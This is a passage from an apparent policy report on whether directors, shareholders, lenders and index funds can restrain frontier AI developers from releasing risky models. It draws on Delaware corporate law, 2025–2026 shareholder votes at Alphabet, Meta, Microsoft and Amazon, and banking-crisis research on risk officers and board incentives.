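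But SB 21 also restricts which company records shareholders can inspect before suing. Shareholders in both the Blue Bell and Boeing cases relied on such records, and Boeing handed over more than 630,000 pages. Shareholders can now usually obtain formal documents, such as minutes and board papers, but not emails. Minutes may be enough to show that a board never discussed safety, but they are less likely to reveal what directors privately knew, which emails helped to establish at Boeing.

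In February 2026, Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the provisions on conflicted deals but did not rule on the inspection rules, according to Klehr's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144*. The state amended its company law again in August. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists three narrow changes, none of them to directors' duties.

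### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh the interests of people outside the company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets a lenient test for whether they have done so. A decision passes if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, even though a launch may make the shares more valuable. Unless there is a conflict or the charter provides otherwise, failing to balance interests as required does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, so an exculpation clause can shield directors from damages for it.

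Only shareholders can enforce this duty, not the people the company might harm, and they must together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough where that is less than 2%. Anthropic's listing made the threshold far easier to reach, because 2% of a company worth $1 trillion would cost $20 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price. A small group of people worried about AI could now qualify. OpenAI is unlisted, so the 2% rule still excludes all but its largest shareholders unless smaller ones join together.

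Shareholders who bring a derivative suit generally must have owned their shares when the board made the decision they are challenging. They would then have to persuade a judge that no sensible person could have approved it. An exculpation clause protects directors only from damages, so shareholders could still ask for an order to stop a release, but they would have very little time to get one before the launch.

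Directors of a public benefit corporation have a duty to consider the public as well as shareholders, which helps a board that wants to be cautious. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk unfit to run a public forum, but the offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors could have considered the public too.

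An ordinary company's board can usually defend delaying a release by arguing that an accident would hurt the company in the long run. That defence is weaker when most of the harm would fall on outsiders. A public benefit corporation's directors can openly consider that harm and choose to wait, but they are also largely free to decide that an early release benefits humanity more.

The company must report to shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its stated benefit, which gives them some help in judging such choices. But the board chooses the objectives and the measures of success, and it does not have to make the report public unless the charter or bylaws require it.

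### How bad news reaches a board

Most directors are part-time and depend on others to tell them what is happening inside the company. A risk committee makes a few of them responsible for overseeing risk and gives them a regular time to discuss it. A chief risk officer is a senior executive who tracks dangers across the company and, ideally, can go to the directors without the chief executive's permission. Internal auditors check whether the company's controls work and report directly to the board.

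Boeing's later experience supports such arrangements, up to a point. In April 2019 the heads of engineering and safety for its commercial aircraft addressed the board for the first time. Muilenburg eventually acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet soon after the first crash. However, setting up a committee does not ensure that many directors learn much from it. Only one director attended more than half of the 18 fact-finding sessions held by the board's new aircraft committee.

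Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider what internal auditors could examine at an AI developer. They divide the work into three levels:

| Level | What auditors would check | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Whether dangerous-capability tests are valid and safeguards block harmful answers | Fast | High |
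| Systems | Access controls, monitoring, protection of model weights and response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve or override a release, and whether concerns reach the board | Slowest | Low |

Governance audits look like the best value for directors. Technical expertise is scarce, and governance audits need less of it than model audits do. They could also reveal that managers had overruled a safety team or left a bad result out of the board's papers.

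Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so an annual audit would miss most of them. More frequent audits would take time from the staff who test and secure the models. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists, because the company can then limit who sees its most sensitive information. But an internal auditor is still an employee and may find it hard to challenge powerful founders.

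Developers have adopted parts of this. Anthropic and OpenAI have board-level safety committees. Many developers have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires them to make someone responsible for assessing their risk management and to report the results to the board or a similar body. Each company can decide how to organise this work. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that developers mostly relied on security certificates and on tests of particular models by outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. They found "little evidence" of checks on governance as a whole or on compliance with safety frameworks. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so some developers presumably already have an audit team, but it is not publicly clear whether any of these teams examines release decisions.

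### Proposals for stricter duties

Delaware's Supreme Court acknowledged in *Marchand* that the oversight duty "may not require as much as some commentators wish". The scholars it cited included John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon, who had argued that directors of the largest banks should be liable for careless risk-taking as well as for bad faith. When such a bank collapses, it damages the other companies its shareholders own, so a gamble that looks good for the bank can still hurt its shareholders. An AI catastrophe could likewise damage the other companies that an AI developer's shareholders own.

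If lawmakers applied this idea to frontier developers, a board that read the test results and carelessly approved a release could be liable. Lawmakers could also take narrower steps, such as requiring directors to receive the results and vote before a release, or allowing a public official to enforce the balancing duty.

Critics usually object that personal liability drives away good directors. Few sensible people would take a part-time job that could bankrupt them if a model they had approved caused a disaster, and those who still accepted might be the least cautious. Lawmakers could cap what a director owes, for instance at a few years' fees, and forbid insurers to cover that amount. Boeing's directors paid nothing themselves after 346 deaths, so directors could be made to pay more without being ruined.

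Another objection is that liability produces paperwork, since a board could document its safety oversight and still approve every release. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) gives this objection some support. After the Boeing decision, the law firm advised companies to document safety oversight in a form they could later show to shareholders, and thought this record might matter even more in litigation than the oversight itself.

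Written records are still useful, because once the minutes show that directors received an alarming test result, they can no longer plead ignorance, and a judge can ask what they did about it. This depends on what management shows them, since a reassuring summary would shield everyone involved from blame without informing the directors. A rule that directors must see the original test results would make such a summary less useful as a defence.

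## Investors and lenders

Shareholders usually sue directors to recover money over a decision the board has already made. Investors can also try to influence a developer before it releases a model by voting, setting terms for new money, or refusing to buy its shares. Lenders can write terms into their loans. How well these methods work depends on how much the developer needs its investors and lenders, and on whether they would gain or lose from a delayed release.

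### Votes and shareholder proposals

At several frontier developers, the founders can outvote everyone else. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, puts the founders' share of the votes at 60.8% at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), although they own less than 20% of either company's economic value. Anthropic's business partners hold non-voting shares that generally become voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but the buyer would still be in a permanent minority. OpenAI's investors can't elect directors. At Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, a large enough group of funds could replace the board.

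Most votes on AI are on shareholder proposals, which are resolutions an investor gets onto the ballot at a company's annual meeting. They are normally advisory, so a board can ignore even one that passes. The table gives the results of some of the main AI-related proposals of 2025 and 2026.

| Meeting | Subject | Share of all votes | Share of outside holders' votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Human-rights effects of AI-driven advertising | 14.3% | No estimate |
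| Alphabet, 2025 | Oversight of data used for AI | 12.3% | No estimate |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Formal AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta, 2025 | Oversight of data used for AI | 9.9% | No estimate |
| Meta, 2026 | Oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
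| Meta, 2026 | Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Oversight of data used for AI | 13.4% | Similar |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Checks on customers' human-rights abuses | 26.3% | Similar |
| Amazon, 2025 | Effect of AI and data centres on climate targets | 20.1% | Similar |
| Amazon, 2026 | Effect of AI and data centres on climate targets | 18.4% | Similar |

The Microsoft results come from Microsoft (2025), and the advertising vote from a database kept by PRI, an investor network. The figures for outside holders are estimates, because Alphabet and Meta don't publish results by class of share. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) assumes that insiders, who hold all the ten-vote shares, voted them with the board. Shareholders cast 1.51 billion votes for the AI data proposal and 10.81 billion against. Subtracting the insiders' 8.36 billion leaves about 2.45 billion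 against, so roughly 38% of the outside votes were in favour. *Meta AGM Results*, from the newsletter corpgov, does the same calculation for Meta with Zuckerberg's shares. If some insiders didn't vote or voted for a proposal, true outside support was lower, so these figures are best read as upper limits.

Shareholder support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta is falling. It averaged 21.4% of all votes in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The subjects changed from year to year, and the 2026 average includes an Amazon proposal for a workers' AI council that got almost no votes. But support also fell for proposals on one subject, misinformation, at Alphabet. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) put outside support for a report on AI misinformation at 45.7% at Alphabet and 56.3% at Meta. Two years later, outside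 support for a misinformation proposal at Alphabet was an estimated 28.6%. Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026) describes a political backlash against environmental and social investing, and a retreat by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds.

None of the proposals in the table was about holding back a dangerous model. The closest was the one on Alphabet's audit committee. SHARE (2026), a Canadian group that represents institutional investors, wanted the board to make that committee formally responsible for how Alphabet develops and deploys AI. Alphabet replied that its directors already had the expertise and that it had set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The new committee met once that year. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to override a board without a clear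 problem and a sensible remedy, and that they may have worried that audit committees have too much to do. The proposal's 11.5% support may therefore understate how many outside shareholders want someone on the board to oversee AI.

### What companies did afterwards

It's hard to find a decision that these votes changed. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats the new risk committee as the only sign of change, and notes that it came before the vote. The committee is more likely the result of a 2025 settlement, in which Alphabet resolved a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust record by promising, among other things, a board committee for risk and compliance.

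In December 2025, more than a quarter of the votes cast by Microsoft shareholders supported a proposal for a report on how well the company detects customers who use its technology to abuse human rights. In June 2026, Microsoft published a summary of its review of the Israeli military's use of its cloud, but it had started that review after press reports. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) criticizes the summary for omitting the review's methods and specific findings. Shareholders will vote on a similar proposal on 8 December 2026. Its backers hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, up from $80 million a year earlier but still a tiny part of the company.

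Investors may soon find it harder to get proposals onto a ballot. A company that wanted to leave one out used to ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, whether they would object. The staff stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025 and all of them in August 2026, according to Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026). Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four of them still reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none of them reached the ballot.

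Investors can sue a company that excludes their shareholder proposal. They filed five such suits in one month early in 2026, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years (Jones Day, *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process*, 2026). In September the SEC proposed to abolish the federal rule on shareholder proposals, arguing that it exceeds the agency's authority (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*, 2026). Without the rule, state law and companies' governing documents would apply. Microsoft has agreed to keep its shareholders' proposal rights through 2027, according to Holloway's *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026).

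### Terms for new money

An investor with no vote can still negotiate terms before investing. In a private funding round, investors can ask for a board seat, for confidential information, or for the right to pay in instalments as the company meets agreed targets. A safety-minded investor could hold back an instalment until an outside evaluator confirmed that a model's safeguards work. No publicly known funding round or loan at a frontier developer has included such a condition.

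Investors have set conditions for other purposes. In 2025 SoftBank made part of its investment in OpenAI depend on the company completing its restructuring, a condition that pushed OpenAI away from its original nonprofit form. Zinner reports that the chipmaker AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, explaining a 2026 funding round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion, pointed to how widely demanding customers had adopted Claude's latest advances (MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*). All three were backing growth, and an investor who asked for slower releases would have competed with them for the same shares.

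Investors' bargaining power also changes with how much money a company needs. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due within a year, out of roughly $900 billion in total, nearly all for computing. With needs that large, investors as a group could have asked for a lot in return for their money. Anthropic estimated that it would keep about $117 billion after the listing and a private sale of shares alongside it, enough to cover more than a year of those commitments without asking investors or lenders for more.

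### Refusing to buy, and selling

SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, called on Anthropic in September to delay its listing over safety concerns (*SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*). In letters in October, it urged three of the banks running the listing, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, to postpone the sale (the letters are collected in SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence*). By early November other potential buyers doubted that Anthropic could keep to its timetable amid a public backlash against AI, according to Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026). Buyers were also disputing the price. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic may need to cut IPO ambitions as investors balk* relayed a report that, after a fall in technology shares, the company might have to accept less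 than the $1.5 trillion valuation it wanted.

Anthropic went public in the week it had planned and raised about $81 billion. Refusing to buy shares works as a check only if too few other people want them.

Selling shares is an even weaker check, because the company neither gains nor loses money when one investor sells to another. A lower share price does hurt managers, because the company must give up a larger stake to raise the same amount and employees' shares are worth less. But an investor who sells out of worry passes the votes to someone less worried. Index funds, which hold the companies on a set list, mostly can't sell a company's shares while it remains on the list.

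### Suppliers that own part of their customer

Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately alongside its listing. The buyers were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers Anthropic loans to help pay the rent on that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of the shares.

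The suppliers' contracts matter more than their non-voting shares, because the contracts cover when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner points out that there is no evidence of a supplier using these rights to pressure the company. Still, a developer needs computing power to train and run a model, so a supplier that withheld it could delay a release more surely than almost any shareholder.

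Google would rarely have a reason to cut Anthropic off. In the invented example, an early release was worth $3 billion to the developer and added a 1% chance of losing the whole $100 billion company. On those figures, Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic would bring it about $0.4 billion of the gain, against an expected loss of $0.13 billion, not counting any extra computing it sold. Google also builds rival models, so if it cut Anthropic off and cited safety, Anthropic and the antitrust authorities would suspect it of trying to weaken a competitor.

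Microsoft is in a similar position with OpenAI. It took a stake of roughly 27% in the 2025 restructuring, sells OpenAI cloud capacity and competes with it. A supplier's informal power can be considerable, but Microsoft used that power against the directors who were trying to restrain management when it offered jobs to Altman and his staff in November 2023.

### Lawsuits over what companies tell investors

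A listed company has to describe its main risks to investors, and they can sue if it misleads them. US law is strictest about share offerings. People who bought shares can claim damages for an important false statement in the offering documents without proving intent to deceive. The banks that ran the sale can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. For later statements, investors generally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX all face the risk of such lawsuits. OpenAI, which is unlisted, has far fewer investors who could sue.

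Safety claims can fall under these rules. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive $1 million, after the SEC accused them of misleading investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. A developer that told investors it had tested a model thoroughly, when its own staff had reported otherwise, would risk a similar penalty.

Investor lawsuits are a limited check because a company can avoid liability by being frank about the risks. It can warn that its models could contribute to a catastrophe and then release one. Vague promises also carry less legal risk than exact ones, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer the "may consider" wording that Stelling and colleagues found in many safety frameworks. Any damages go to investors who overpaid for shares, not to people hurt by the model.

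No publicly known securities lawsuit challenges a frontier developer's claims that a model was safe to release. *Shareholders say Microsoft’s AI story doesn’t match reality as Azure's growth plateaus* (Okemwa, 2026) describes a suit about commercial success, in which investors allege that Microsoft exaggerated how well its Copilot assistant and its partnership with OpenAI were doing. Disclosure may be more useful for helping investors question companies than for supporting lawsuits. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would still hold if the company missed a revenue target.

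### Loans and credit ratings

Lenders seem likely to favor caution. A bank that has lent the developer $10 billion gets the same interest whether or not an early release succeeds, so it has no share in the $3 billion gain. If a disaster would wipe out both the company and the loan, the extra 1% risk costs the bank $0.1 billion in expectation, so it should prefer to wait.

A lender could act on this through a covenant, which is a promise by the borrower in the loan contract. If the borrower breaks it, the lender can demand its money back or stop lending. Covenants usually limit further debt or require regular accounts, but a covenant could equally require the developer to follow its own safety framework and report any exception before a release.

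But a lender also wants to be paid on time. If a delay cost the developer so many customers that its chance of default rose by more than one percentage point, the same bank would want the release. Some lenders have little exposure to the developer because they lend to a separate company that owns a data centre. The building and chips secure these loans, and the contracts deal with construction and rent. The richest developers hardly need lenders' permission. Alphabet's operations brought in $164.7 billion of cash in 2025, well above the $91.4 billion it spent on buildings and equipment.

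Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, could give AI developers a financial reason to be cautious by lowering the ratings of those that act recklessly. In a typical year, far fewer than 1% of companies with good ratings ("investment grade") default. An agency that believed a release added a 1% chance of ruin would therefore have to cut the developer's rating sharply, which would raise its borrowing costs. But nobody can measure that probability, and agencies work mainly from accounts and past defaults.

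### The case for caution by diversified funds

A large pension or index fund has a financial interest closer to the public's than other shareholders do. It owns shares in almost every listed company, so it bears some of the financial loss when one company damages the others.

Suppose a fund owns 5% of the developer and 5% of every other listed firm, and that $400 billion of the $1,000 billion harm would fall on those other firms. The fund's share of the gain from an early release is 5% of $3 billion, or $0.15 billion. Its expected loss is 5% × 1% × ($100 billion + $400 billion), or $0.25 billion, so it prefers delay. A founder who owns 5% of the developer and nothing else would gain the same $0.15 billion but has an expected loss of only $0.05 billion, so the founder prefers release. The fund would want to wait whenever the added risk exceeded 0.6%, compared with 3% for the developer and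 0.3% for society.

(If the developer's $100 billion went to victims in proportion to their losses, the other firms would get $40 billion back. The fund's expected loss would fall to $0.23 billion, which doesn't change its choice.)

Two assumptions matter more. First, other listed companies may also gain from an early release, by using the model or by selling chips to run it, and the fund would favour release if those gains came to more than $2 billion. This is a serious objection because Nvidia and the cloud companies make up a large part of most index funds. Second, the developer may gain mostly by taking customers from rivals that the fund also owns. If $2 billion of the $3 billion came from those rivals, the fund's net gain would be only $0.05 billion, and it would have more reason to wait. Either way, the fund's accounts leave out the $600 billion of harm to people and organisations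 outside the stock market, even though many of those people are its own pensioners.

### Why funds seldom act on that interest

Fund managers earn very little from voting their funds' shares well. In the example, delay is worth $0.1 billion to the fund. A manager who charges 0.05% of assets a year would collect an extra $50,000 annually from that gain, hardly enough to pay one analyst to study AI safety. Competing funds would get the same benefit for free.

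Joint action would spread the cost, but it is legally risky. US investors who agree to act together and own more than 5% of a company's voting shares must make detailed disclosures as a group. In February 2025 the SEC's staff warned large passive investors that they could lose their simpler reporting status if they pressed management too hard, for example by making their votes for directors depend on a change of policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they studied the guidance. In 2024 Texas and ten other states had sued the three big index managers, accusing them of conspiring through their shareholdings to cut coal production. A judge let most of that case proceed in 2025. A joint request that several AI developers slow their releases would invite the same accusation, because the funds own shares in the competing developers.

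Actual votes give the theory little support. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, about as diversified as an investor can be, backed a 2026 proposal for a report on how Google's products might help governments carry out surveillance and censorship, Fortune (2026) reported. The proposal won 6% of all votes at Alphabet and an estimated 18.5% of outside votes. At the same meeting, an estimated 96% of outside votes went to a proposal to give every share one vote. Outside investors were willing to vote against Alphabet's founders, but most did not do so over AI. Nobody offered them a vote on delaying a dangerous model, so we can only guess how they would vote on one. Next year's proposals may not settle the question either, since those SOC Investment Group has filed at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle are about the financial return on AI spending.

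The best-known success for this kind of investor came at the oil company ExxonMobil in May 2021, when a small hedge fund called Engine No. 1 won three of the twelve board seats with about 0.02% of the shares. Exxon had no controlling shareholder, and BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each backed some of the fund's candidates. Exxon's returns had been poor for years, so Engine No. 1 could argue that the company was wasting its owners' money as well as neglecting the shift away from fossil fuels. This gave funds that would have hesitated to vote on climate grounds alone a financial reason to support its candidates.

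Exxon then promised to reach net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, a target that leaves out the fuel its customers burn. It also kept expanding, and in 2023 agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a large shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. Oil prices had risen sharply by then, and the new directors may have thought the purchase was good business. In January 2024 Exxon sued two investors to keep their climate proposal off the ballot, and they withdrew it. CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the United States, voted against the whole board in protest, but shareholders re-elected every director.

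A similar campaign could succeed at Microsoft or Amazon, but not at Alphabet or Meta while their founders keep voting control. It would also need the kind of financial grievance that Exxon's shareholders had, and shareholders in a fast-growing AI company may not have one until after an accident. Engine No. 1 took about six months to win its seats on Exxon's board. Developers release major models more often than that, so new directors would probably join too late to affect the release that alarmed investors, though they could affect a later one.

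## What banking shows about boards, owners and personal liability

There hasn't been an AI catastrophe, so nobody has been able to compare cautious and careless developers after one. Banks are the best-studied substitute. Thousands have failed, listed banks publish detailed accounts, and lawmakers have changed the rules on who pays for a failure often enough for economists to compare the results.

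Banks, like frontier AI developers, can cause losses that their owners don't fully bear. A bank's shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. Depositors, other banks and the wider economy bear the rest, and governments often rescue a large bank to keep its failure from spreading.

Suppose a bank has $10 million from shareholders and $90 million from depositors. It can make a bet with a 90% chance of gaining $1.5 million and a 10% chance of losing $30 million. On average, the bet loses $1.65 million (0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 30 = −1.65). But the shareholders can lose only their $10 million, so on average they gain $0.35 million (0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.35), and a board that serves them well should take the bet. Depositors who understood the bet would want at least $2 million in extra interest, which is more than the bet could earn, but they have no reason to ask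 for it if they expect the government to cover their losses.

### Powerful risk officers and compulsory ones

Banks have long employed people to restrain this kind of betting. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) measured how much power these people had at the listed parent companies of US banks, known as bank holding companies. The 72 companies in the study held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007. The index combined six facts: whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer and was among the company's five best-paid people, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, whether the risk committee had an independent director who had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

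They measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11% less tail risk. The pattern also held from 1995 to 2010 when they compared each bank with itself in other years, so a permanently cautious culture can't fully explain the pattern.

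A change in culture could still explain the link between strong risk officers and lower risk. A bank that becomes more cautious may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time, and Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that this is very hard to tell apart from a real effect of the officer. Their further statistical tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk did not fully explain the link. Other results suggest that the banks that most needed a strong risk officer were the least inclined to appoint one. Banks with high tail risk in the Russian debt crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did.

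The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of the board, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used this law as a natural experiment on 94 banks. It compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied, before and after the change. Both groups faced the rest of the act, so a difference between them should reflect the new committee or officer. The paper also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with similar banks just below it.

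Risk fell after the law passed, but the committees and officers don't seem to have been the cause. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports 120 versions of the researchers' test, with the data extended to 2018. The committees and officers were associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the versions and significantly higher risk in 14%, with no clear effect in the other 83%.

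This is stronger evidence about cause than the index provides, but it covers only banks that had no committee or officer until the law made them appoint one. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public filings whether the new officers were competent or actually reported to the board, so they could have counted a bank as having a chief risk officer even if its traders ignored that person. Ellul and Yerramilli scored banks higher for rank, pay and frequent meetings, and almost every large bank had some kind of risk officer by the end of the period they studied. Both results could be correct if a risk officer reduces risk only when that person has real power.

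Earlier research is also mixed. Balasubramanyan and colleagues describe one study in which banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, and another in which banks that hired a risk officer went on to use more derivatives. The researchers in the second study attributed this to moral licensing, the tendency of people to feel freer to take risks after doing something responsible. More recently, *Risk governance*, a study of US bank holding companies, linked tail risk and performance to whether boards set out how much risk they would accept, though this link is also a correlation.

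Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* that a risk committee is worth having even if it doesn't make the bank safer. Many large banks set one up before the law required it, and on average the committees did not lower the banks' risk. A committee that helps directors take the right amount of risk for shareholders may do its job perfectly and still approve the bet in the example.

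### Boards and owners that served shareholders

Managers often want less risk than shareholders do. A shareholder can invest in a hundred companies and lose little if one fails, while a manager whose bank fails loses a job and a reputation, and may have skills that are worth little elsewhere. Giving shareholders more power should therefore lead a bank to take more risk.

Luc Laeven and Ross Levine studied risk-taking at more than 250 large banks in 48 countries in *Bank governance, regulation and risk taking* (2009). Their main measure was the z-score, which adds a bank's return on assets to its ratio of capital to assets, then divides the sum by the standard deviation of that return. The score is the number of standard deviations by which profits would have to fall to wipe out the bank's capital, so a lower score means a higher risk of insolvency. Banks with a powerful large owner had lower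 scores. The effect of regulation also depended on who owned the bank. For instance, deposit insurance was associated with more risk mainly where a large owner could take advantage of it. But owners choose which banks to buy, so the link between large owners and risk may exist because people who like risk buy riskier banks.

The 2007–08 crisis let economists see how banks fared after such risks went wrong. Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, studied the share returns of large banks from July 2007 to December 2008. The sample included 164 banks in 31 countries, according to *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?* (Stulz, 2012). Banks with boards rated as shareholder-friendly on the usual measures generally did worse. They had not been safer before the crisis, and by one measure they had been closer to default.

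Beltratti and Stulz favour the explanation that these banks had taken risks that investors liked at the time. In Stulz's figures, shares in one group of banks returned an average of 39% in 2006 and then lost 85% in the crisis, while shares in another group returned 26% and then lost 15%. Banks with more shareholders' money and more deposits did better, so capital and funding seem to have mattered more than boards.

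Pension funds, mutual funds and other institutional investors don't appear to have restrained risk-taking in these data. Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, examined 296 large financial firms in 30 countries. Those with more institutional ownership had a higher estimated chance of default and more volatile shares before the crisis, and bigger losses during it. Ellul and Yerramilli also found more tail risk at US banks with more institutional owners. These findings give some reason to doubt that diversified funds will restrain AI developers. At banks, the funds apparently gave more weight to the gains from risk, or to the expectation of a rescue, than to possible damage to their other holdings.

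In Erkens and colleagues' sample, firms with more independent directors had not taken more risk before the crisis, but their shares still fell further. This seems to be because their boards raised more new capital after the crisis began. Selling new shares at a very low price hurts existing shareholders but makes lenders safer, and the cost of insuring these firms' debt against default fell when they announced such sales. Among firms that had not raised capital, board independence was not linked to worse returns.

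This is one of the few signs that outside directors will act against shareholders' immediate interest. Regulators were pressing banks to raise capital, so the decision may not have been entirely the directors' own. They also acted after the risky loans and securities were on the books and the danger was visible. A board that acts this late can still save a bank, but it could do little about a model whose weights are already online.

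Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2012), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis, by both balance-sheet and market measures, and performed worse during it. The pattern did not come from powerful chief executives choosing friendly experts to approve their plans. In a 2010 draft, Minton and colleagues suggested that experts may better understand how much a government guarantee is worth to shareholders. As in the other studies of boards, the evidence is a correlation, and banks that already planned complicated trades might have recruited experts for that reason.

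Expert directors also raised Ellul and Yerramilli's index if they sat on the risk committee. The same person can be asked to find profitable risks or to police them, so this doesn't have to be a contradiction. Critics of Anthropic's trust want trustees who know more about AI safety, but the banking evidence suggests these critics should care just as much about whose interests the trustees have to serve.

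The amount of capital a bank holds follows a similar pattern. *Corporate governance and bank capitalization strategies* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues, 2015) studied banks in many countries from 2003 to 2011 and found that those with features investors usually welcome, such as a chair who is not also chief executive, tended to hold less capital. Holding less capital raises shareholders' returns in good years but leaves others with more of the losses in bad years. This can happen even when directors are honest and diligent, because "good governance" normally means that a board makes managers serve the owners, and owners who can pass on their losses benefit when the bank takes more risk.

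### Executives who lost fortunes

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2009) found that US banks did no better in the crisis when their chief executives had more of their own money at stake. If anything, they did worse. Banks that paid larger bonuses or more options didn't do worse either. This doesn't fit the common explanation that bankers caused the crisis by gambling with other people's money. The chief executives in the study had not sold their shares in anticipation of the crisis, and they suffered enormous losses. James Cayne of Bear Stearns had the largest stake among the executives Stulz lists, worth about $1.06 billion, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers had the second largest, at $912 million. Both firms collapsed in 2008.

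Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that chief executives took these risks because they believed shareholders would benefit. *The Wages of Failure* (2010), by Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann, drew attention to money that executives had already taken out. From 2000 to 2008, the top executive team at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and the team at Lehman received about $1 billion. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) examined pay and share trading at 14 of the largest US financial institutions and also found that incentives mattered. They recommended that executives receive only shares and options that they cannot sell or exercise until at least two years after leaving.

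The dispute is about whether the executives foresaw the danger. Neither side has shown that a large shareholding makes an executive careful, and there is little reason to expect it to. Like any other shareholder, an executive gains when a risk succeeds and can lose no more than the value of the shares when it fails. The heads of frontier developers hold some of the largest stakes in the world, but outsiders can infer almost nothing from this about how cautious they will be.

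### Liability beyond the original investment

The best causal evidence comes from nineteenth-century bankers who could lose more than their shares. Under the common law in New England, a husband traditionally took ownership of his wife's movable property when they married, and his creditors could seize it. New state laws let wives keep that property in their own names, but only if they married after the law took effect. Two bankers in the same town could therefore have very different amounts to lose if their bank failed, depending on when they had married.

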